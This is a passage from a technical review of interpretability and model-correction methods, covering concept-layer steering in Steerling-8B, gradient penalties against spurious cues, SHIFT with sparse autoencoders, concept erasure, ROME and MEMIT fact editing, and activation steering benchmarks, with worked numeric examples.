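To amplify a concept, the software scales its direction to length 1, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds it to the activity for every blank token. It does this at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Some directions affect the output more than others, so γ depends on the concept:

γ = target increase / largest increase that the direction can cause in any token's score

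If a direction of length 1 can raise a score by at most 0.5 and the target is 2, γ is 4. Researchers can steer ordinary language models in a similar way, but they first have to estimate a direction for the concept. Steerling-8B already has one in its weights. But the later layers transform what the software adds, so researchers can't predict the full effect from the exact sum.

To suppress a concept, the software subtracts its direction and also lowers the scores of words the concept makes more likely. A ReLU limits the score reduction to those words. Without it, subtracting the concept's effect from every word's score would raise the scores of words that point the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about academic publishing.

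Steering did not work reliably at first. For roughly a third of concepts, including many of the rarer ones, the activation stayed near zero however large γ was. Madsen and colleagues therefore added training on about 400 million tokens, with labels for individual tokens instead of whole passages. This training added a concept's direction at the labelled tokens, then rewarded a high activation for that concept and a high probability for words typical of it.

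The researchers tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either one is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Early version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
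| Early version, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Later version, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was clearly worse. Even the later version's combined score was only about equal to the score from prompting the early version. The later version also had better training data, so the special training was not the only difference. In a separate test that changed only the special training, text quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept rating from 1.21 to 1.24.

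Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, had earlier reported a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept rating from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered text quality by 16%, from 1.63 to 1.37. A Mistral model again gave the ratings, and Nguyen did not test describing the concept in the prompt.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. In the smallest test model, the same list of concepts took up 89%. If the list stayed the same size, its share would fall below 1% in the largest language models.

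The cost in performance is harder to establish. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept-based versions of two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that uses diffusion. They then fitted curves relating computation to loss:

lowest loss = constant × computation^α

For left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it, so ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, α changed from −0.053 to −0.072. Madsen and colleagues describe the change as a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

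Madsen and colleagues explain that models with a concept layer probably only appear to improve faster in these numbers, because the long list of concepts held back the smallest models and made the later improvement look steeper.

The ordinary and concept-based models can be compared directly over only a factor of ten in computation, although the paper describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The ordinary models used about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the concept-based ones used 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² and has no ordinary counterpart. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best curve predicted. There is no sign that the penalty for using concepts grows rapidly, but nobody has directly measured it at this size.

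Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models that used 2 to 16 times more computation. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B by 2 to 4 points but trailed the other four by 8 to 16. The gap was wider after Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions. It then averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models. Differences in training data and methods could explain some of these gaps, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

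### Whether larger models are more interpretable

In the smaller test models, four measures of interpretability all improved with more computation. Madsen and colleagues used these results to predict the values for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction from concepts | 91.5% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between names and favoured words (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
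| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The first two measures were slightly worse than predicted. The overlap was better than predicted, but worse than the 0.62 that a second method predicted by considering model size and training data separately. Instruction training then nearly doubled the overlap.

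The detection error is almost uninformative because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have an error of about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% is much better evidence that the model detects concepts.

Larger models mainly had less overlap and lower detection error, while more training text mainly improved the match between names and words. With a fixed amount of computation, developers have to choose between a larger model and more text, so they can't get the best result on every measure.

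## Marking evidence a network should ignore

Most networks have no concept layer, but a person can still object to the evidence behind a prediction. For example, a bird classifier may label a jay correctly because of the feeder underneath it. The label is already right, so correcting it can't fix the problem. The person needs a way to mark the feeder as irrelevant while keeping the label.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

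Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such objections into a term in the loss function. A person marks parts of an input as irrelevant, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The measure of sensitivity is the *input gradient*, which is how fast the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The loss has three terms:

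prediction loss + λ₁ × sum of (*A* × *G*)² + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

*A* is 1 for each input value the person marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others. *G* is the gradient of the sum of all classes' log probabilities with respect to the input. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

Suppose a photograph shows a jay at a feeder, so that "blue" and "feeder" are both 1, and the person has marked "feeder" as irrelevant. With two classes, *G* equals (1 − 2 × probability) × the input's weight. Here are two possible classifiers, with λ₁ = 0.1 and the small weight penalty left out:

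| Score for "blue jay" | Probability | Prediction loss | *G* for feeder | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × blue + 1.7 × feeder | 0.90 | 0.105 | −1.36 | 0.185 | 0.290 |
| 2.2 × blue | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |

The prediction loss is the same for both, so only the penalty favours the classifier that ignores feeders.

The method doesn't reward large gradients for relevant inputs. Even in a good network, these gradients can be small when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

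Developers normally choose settings like λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, but if the validation photographs also show jays at feeders, a weak penalty tends to score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about the same size.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, while the same design got 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised accuracy to about 96%. The researchers had added the squares themselves, so no one had to find them.

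The method may not need many marked images. In a dataset of small artificial images that two different rules classified equally well, marking 50 images (0.2% of the dataset) was enough to move the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included marked images. Otherwise, it took about 1,000 marked images.

### Correcting explanations in a loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed collecting the marks while the model learns, an approach they called *explanatory interactive learning*. Their method, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

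1. The software picks an unlabelled example that should be informative, often one about which the model is uncertain.
2. It shows the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, which alters the example many times, records the predictions and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation.
3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not count.
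4. The software turns the marks into new training examples and retrains the model.

The new examples are copies of the original with the marked part changed and the label kept. For the jay, the software could replace the feeder with random pixels or with the same area from another photograph of a jay. Unlike the gradient penalty, this also works for models that have no gradients, such as random forests.

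Teso and Kersting compared both kinds of correction on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of every training image and 85% with three. It was also 85% with the gradient penalty. A program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete.

Expert judgement played a larger part in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), a study of sugar beet. The researchers trained a network to tell healthy leaf samples from ones infected with a fungus in images recorded at many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy seemed suspiciously high. Explanations of the network's predictions showed that for infected samples it relied on the nutrient gel around the leaf, which reflected light differently from the gel around healthy samples.

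A plant physiologist examined the explanations and decided the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a gradient penalty. They describe the interaction as simulated, because the expert did not correct images one at a time.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
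| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the full image | 50% | 82% |

On the original images, the correction seems to make the network worse. Its benefit shows only on images where the background no longer indicates the correct answer. Similarly, a network that recognised horses by a source tag printed on the photographs stopped focusing on the tag after the correction, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

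The penalty did not always work. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, no setting that Schramowski and colleagues tried made the network ignore the background completely. They attribute this to the photographs lacking wavelengths that make healthy and diseased tissue easier to tell apart.

### Judging features with SHIFT

A mask can exclude a region of a photograph, but not just one property of that region. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method in which a person judges a model's internal features instead.

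They tested it on a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The classifier was a weighted sum of the activity in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Sparse autoencoders split the model's activity into features. Software then estimates how much the loss would change if each feature were zero, as gradient × (0 − activation). For a feature with a gradient of −0.3 and an activation of 2, the loss would rise by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points, and found 67 important features.
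2. **Judge them.** The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women.
3. **Switch off the irrelevant features.**
4. **Retrain, if necessary,** on the same biographies, to recover any accuracy lost in step 3.

The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly only about half the time.

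| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With 67 judgements and no new labels, the researchers almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. On average, their judgements worked as well as using gender labels to choose 55 features, with both methods giving 88.5%. When they tried to judge single neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

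Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody knew about beforehand. In this experiment, though, the researchers did the judging themselves, and they had built the training set around gender, so the result doesn't show how often someone would recognise a cue they weren't expecting.

### Whether the features are reliable enough

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. The score is the improvement from switching off features, divided by the possible improvement. For the biographies above, it would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

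The researchers replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions after looking at cases where the ratings differed. The language model also tended to miss features related to a concept.

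They also tried selecting features with a probe trained to detect gender, which needs no judge. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for autoencoders, similarly selects features by their effect on a probe, to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language model. This is a fast way to compare autoencoders, but to train a gender probe, someone must first know that gender is the problem and label it.

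There are more serious doubts about the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in this activity, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones.

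Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders with near-random directions nearly match trained ones on standard evaluations, including one that edits a single fact about a city (0.73 against 0.72). They describe this as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders themselves.

SHIFT's result on biographies doesn't depend on such evaluations, because Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy directly. The more worrying finding for SHIFT is that autoencoders miss rare features, since people can't reject a spurious cue that isn't on the list. The features in Marks and colleagues' autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in activity.

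### Automated corrections

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CBM-HNMU, which automates both the search and the judgement. It first finds classes that an image classifier often confuses. It then trains a small concept bottleneck, with concepts written by ChatGPT, to imitate the classifier on those classes. It adds up how much each concept lowered the score of the right class or raised the score of a wrong prediction on validation images, and sets the weights of the most harmful concepts to zero.

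The last step transfers this correction to the original network by *distillation*, which means training one model to match another's outputs. The network learns to match the corrected bottleneck's predictions for the confused classes and its own earlier predictions for all others. Across five image datasets, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.64 percentage points, and the largest average gain was 1.03 points.

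This procedure treats a concept as harmful if it contributes to mistakes on the validation images. If the jays in those images also sit at feeders, "feeder" mostly contributes to correct answers and the software will keep it. CBM-HNMU can therefore reduce ordinary confusion between classes, but it is poorly suited to removing irrelevant concepts that help the network answer correctly.

*Topological Concept Representations* (TCR), published in October 2026, deals with a different problem, which affects several methods that erase a concept from a representation so that a linear probe can no longer find it. If the network represents the background and the bird in overlapping directions, erasing one damages the other. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to separate the two before erasing either.

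TCR scores each concept by how much better a probe predicts it from the representation than a constant guess would. It then measures how much erasing one concept lowers the score of another. Suppose "jay" scores 0.6 and "feeder" scores 0.5. If erasing "feeder" lowers "jay" to 0.24, the relative loss is 1 − 0.24/0.6 = 0.6. If erasing "jay" lowers "feeder" to 0.3, the relative loss is 0.4. TCR multiplies the average loss, 0.5, by the smaller original score, also 0.5, to get an overlap of 0.25.

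These numbers define a landscape in which each concept is a hill as high as its score, and the pass between two hills is as high as their overlap. With many concepts, TCR keeps only the passes at which separate groups of hills first join. A user specifies a new landscape, for example by keeping the "jay" hill at the same height and lowering its pass to "feeder". Gradient descent then adjusts a transformation of the representation until its landscape matches the user's.

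Pont and Garth tested this on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and on professional biographies, with a different language model from the one Marks and colleagues used. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. LEACE is a standard erasure method.

| Change to the representation | Waterbirds | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 78.8% |
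| Erase the concept with LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% |
| Separate with TCR, then erase with LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| Erase directly with TCR | 71.2% | 86.5% |

On two other text datasets, separating the concepts before applying LEACE improved its results by about eight points. The concept labels came from the datasets, so here too someone must already know which concept to remove.

### Recognising the cue

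People can correct an explanation fairly well when they know what it should look like. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. On average, their boxes covered 76% of the true area in the first study and 78% in the second. In the first study, coverage was 88% for easy images and 62% for hard ones. It was also lower when the model's box had been wrong (69%) than when it had been right (80%).

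The model was fictitious, so nobody trained a model with these corrections. Participants also knew they were looking for a face. The owner of a bird classifier first has to realise that feeders are a problem, which may take knowledge of birds and of how people photograph them. Ross and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, because those patients had received better care. A doctor could spot that mistake, but many other people would accept it.

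### Substitutes for a rejected cue

Even if the person recognises the cue, the network may replace it with another. If someone marks only the feeder, the network can still use the garden fence behind it, which may predict jays almost as well. Masking the whole background, as in the sugar beet study, removes both cues. It would not help if the light in photographs taken at feeders also changed the colour of the plumage.

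Ross and colleagues used this tendency deliberately. They trained a series of networks, penalizing each for relying on the inputs that had mattered most to the earlier ones, so that an expert could choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares. But by the end of the series, some predictions depended on the squares again, perhaps because the penalties had made the digits themselves harder to use.

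Retraining after SHIFT carries a similar risk, because the biographies still link gender to profession. In that experiment, retraining did not bring gender back, and the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell slightly further. Erasure can also be incomplete. Pont and Garth's main results count a concept as removed when a linear probe can barely detect it, but a more complex classifier might still use it.

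New explanations may reveal a substitute cue, but measuring its effect requires test examples in which the cue doesn't appear with its usual label, such as leaves with altered backgrounds or biographies of male nurses.

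## Weight edits and activation steering in a trained network

A person can change one rule or fact in a trained network without retraining it. *Model editing* calculates a change to a small part of the weights that is meant to leave everything else unchanged. *Steering* changes the network's activity instead of its weights.

### Rewriting a classifier's rule from one picture

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training data. They took one photograph of a police van and made a copy in which snow texture replaced the road. They then edited one layer in three steps:

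1. Record what the layer receives for the snowy copy. This is the *key*.
2. Record what the layer produces for the original photograph. This is the *value*.
3. Change the layer's weights so that the key now leads to the value, while changing its response to other inputs as little as possible.

After the edit, the later layers receive similar numbers for snow and for ordinary road. The method doesn't use the label "police van". The edit also reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, whereas ordinary training on the same picture did not.

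The side effects were small. On 246 test photographs that contained snow, the edit caused three more errors, lowering accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%. A person still has to choose the concept carefully, because this edit would be wrong if a class could only be recognised by its snow.

A second edit removed a spurious feature. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made the image-and-text network CLIP classify household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues again used one example, this time to edit a layer so that it treated the written word as a blank area. This corrected every such error in their test. The owner of the bird classifier could try the same with a feeder by covering it with plain background in one photograph.

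In a larger test, software altered concepts in existing photographs, for example by giving vehicles wooden wheels. Weight edits based on three pictures from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Ordinary training on the same pictures reduced errors in the class they came from but typically caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

### How ROME changes one fact

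*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to facts in language models. The paper's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can make a model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle".

Each layer of such a model contains a block with two weight matrices. ROME treats the second matrix, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of numbers that reaches *W* when the model reads the last token of the subject's name. The value *v* is what *W* produces from it, and it carries information about the subject. To store a new pair, ROME calculates

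*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

- *Ŵ* is the edited matrix.
- *k* is the subject's key and *v* is the new value.
- *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the value wanted and the value *W* produces now.
- *C* is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over the other keys, and shows which directions they use most. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

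The formula adds a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. This makes *Ŵk* exactly equal to *v* while minimizing the sum of squared changes to the other keys' values.

Suppose *W* returns every key unchanged and already stores the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1), so *C* has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The Space Needle's key is (2, 1), which *W* currently maps to (2, 1), and the value for "Paris" is (2, 3).

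- *C*⁻¹*k* = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)
- *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2
- Λ = (0, 2) / 2 = (0, 1)
- The added matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), so *Ŵ* has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 2).

The key (2, 1) now produces (2, 3), as intended. But (2, 0) produces (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), and (0, 1) produces (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). The squared changes add up to 2. Without *C* in the formula, they would add up to 2.72. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a new key usually overlaps less with the others.

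ROME computes *k* and *v* before applying the formula. It calculates *k* as an average over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To find *v*, it uses gradient descent to search for an output of the layer that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

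Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. The table shows results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Method | New answer | New answer, question rephrased | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
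| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Train one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Train one layer, with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from edited models. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from the third method in the table, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

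### From one edit to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, calculates one change for many facts:

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of *K* is a new key, and the matching column of *R* is that key's new value minus its current value. *C*₀ has the same role as *C* but is scaled by a setting that controls how strongly MEMIT protects existing associations.

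*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs. In the Space Needle example, with *C*₀ equal to *C*, MEMIT would produce (2, 2.33) instead of (2, 3) and change each stored value by 0.67 instead of 1. MEMIT can compensate for this partial change by spreading each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

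After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the three measures in the table above. ROME, which had to make its edits one after another, began to deteriorate at around 32 edits and scored about 50% on each measure after all 10,000. Ordinary training scored 99.4% on the new answers but made the model's text extremely repetitive.

### Consequences that do not follow

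Editing a fact in a model should also change whatever follows from that fact. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas, the model should also name Prince as Nicholas's sibling. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences, along with related facts that should stay the same. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand.

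ROME, MEMIT and a third editing method averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Accuracy was especially low on questions about logical consequences for well-known subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8% of logical questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on popular subjects. In a sample of ROME's failures, the model repeated the old answer in only 20–27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or avoided answering.

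Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and 29 on another. The model can then combine the new fact with others as it processes the prompt. ROME did better on larger models, so these results may understate how well it could work on current ones. However, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical consequences as the most challenging category.

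Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are separate associations for MEMIT, so each needs its own edit.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's designers chose which layers to edit by *causal tracing*. They added random noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer answer correctly. They then restored the original activity at one place in the network and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and ROME's edits also worked best there on average.

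*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If editing worked by replacing a fact where it was stored, these facts should have been harder to change by editing the usual layers.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Success averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing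 methods and measures.

An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough contribution from one layer could outweigh the old fact contributed by another. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact.

### Damage from many edits, and the state of large-scale editing

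MEMIT's 10,000 edits were made in one batch, but someone keeping a model up to date would make edits over months, each on top of the last. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by making edits to GPT-J one at a time. As edits accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts, and eventually the model broke down. GPT-J lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

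Longer sequences of edits gave worse results. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 7,000 edits to LLaMA-3, MEMIT scored zero on every measure. After 15,000 edits with a later method, AlphaEdit, the model recalled only 2% of the new facts. With MEMOIR's own method, it recalled 87%, or 78% when the questions were rephrased, and 98% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

*UltraEdit* (2025) reports up to 2 million edits with high accuracy. It calculates each change in one step from two lists of numbers, the layer's input for the fact and the gradient at its output. Before using them, it standardises every number *z*:

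standardised *z* = (*z* − running mean) / running standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover all edits so far. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that UltraEdit and another long-lasting editor both depend on this step. Without it, performance collapsed in a test with 20,000 edits.

Subtracting the mean helps because it removes what the edits have in common. Suppose two edits have the gradients (5, 1) and (6, 0), and the running mean is (5, 0). The original gradients point in nearly the same direction, so each edit would disturb the other. After subtraction they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are perpendicular. The running mean also becomes more accurate with every edit. Ma and colleagues found that later edits worked better when the model had received the earlier ones than when it hadn't. Their proof that the method stays stable assumes that the gradients'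 distribution changes more and more slowly, which they could check only indirectly.

These results strongly suggest that a few thousand weight edits don't always ruin a model, but they don't show whether the model can use its new facts well. Ma and colleagues define a good edit as one after which the model recalls the new fact, answers rephrased questions about it and keeps unrelated facts unchanged. This definition leaves out the consequences of the new fact, which Cohen and colleagues tested. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could still follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for the paper's own method fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

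Some researchers avoid weight edits altogether. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes them as unstable over long sequences of edits. Its system retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer as the model generates text. The system outperformed earlier continual-editing methods on three benchmarks.

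### Steering with a direction

ROME changes one association. Steering is more often used for broader properties of a text, such as its tone or how truthful it is. The simplest method finds a direction as a simple post-hoc bottleneck does, by subtracting two averages:

*s* = average of *h* with the concept − average of *h* without it

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, and *s* is the *steering vector*. Software can change *h* in several ways, which *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes in a common framework. The table uses a photograph with *h* = (2, 1) and the "blue feathers" direction from the first section, *s* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The strength of the concept is *h* · *s*, which is 2.0 before steering.

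| Operation | Formula | New *h* | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with α = 3 | *h* + α*s* | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 |
| Project out | *h* − (*h* · *s*)*s* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Reflect | *h* − 2(*h* · *s*)*s* | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 |

Adding a concept's direction to the activations strengthens the concept by the same amount for every input. Projecting the direction out removes however much of the concept is present, and reflecting the activations along it replaces the concept with its opposite.

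Gaintseva and colleagues proved that projecting out is a special case of the erasure method LEACE. Projecting out is the smallest change that stops a linear classifier from detecting the concept, provided that the numbers in *h* are uncorrelated, average 0 and have equal variance. Real networks usually don't meet these conditions, so plain projection may disturb other properties more than necessary.

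Too large an α damages the text, and the best value differs between vectors. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), finding it can require generating hundreds of responses for each vector.

### Contrasting examples or autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of ready-made directions, so nobody has to collect examples for each concept. But it may not have a feature for the concept someone wants, and a person or program still has to choose among its features. Ostermann and colleagues rate vectors from contrasting examples as needing little data and computation, and autoencoders as needing a lot of both.

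Choosing a feature by its name can also mislead, because the name may poorly describe the effect of amplifying the feature. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, which depend on the encoder, but steering adds the feature's direction from the decoder.

Suppose two features both activate on texts about tenancy. One has the direction (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and the output weights for the word "lease" are (2, 0.1). Adding three times the first direction raises the score of "lease" by 6. Adding three times the second raises it by only 0.3, because "lease" has little weight in that dimension. In a real network with many layers, the surest way to test whether a feature affects the output is to amplify it and see which words become more likely. In 2025, Arad and colleagues distinguished features that affect outputs from features that only detect inputs, and found that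 the first kind steers better.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares ways of putting a concept into a model's answers. For example, the model might have to answer a programming question while referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each answer gets three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. In the original comparison, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, while sparse-autoencoder features were not competitive.

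Two methods from 2026 try to improve on this. Bao and colleagues train the direction and its strength together, which removes the search for α. They add the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, rather than to every token the model writes. The model still attends to the changed prompt as it writes, so the concept can reach the answer without repeated interference. On AxBench, this outperformed adding vectors to the whole text.

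Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, went further and scored higher than prompting on all six models they tested:

| Model | Prompting, overall | MetaSteer, overall | Prompting, instruction | MetaSteer, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
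| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

MetaSteer expressed the concept more strongly, but it followed the instruction less well on five of the six models. Its advantage was smallest on the model that already responded best to prompts.

The comparison is less favourable to steering than it looks, because MetaSteer trains small additions to the attention weights rather than adding a vector to the model's activity. These weights control how tokens use information from one another, and the additions are trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The same additions serve every concept, so the model still needs the concept in its input. MetaSteer therefore resembles fine-tuning a model to follow requests that include a concept. The test concepts were new to it, but its training data came from AxBench's creators, which may have helped.

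### Steering along a curve

A straight direction is a poor fit for concepts that lie on a curve, such as the circle of weekdays in some language models. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any of the days. A path along the circle passes through Wednesday and Thursday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the model's activity for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then tested replacing the model's activity with points along the curve and with points along a straight line.

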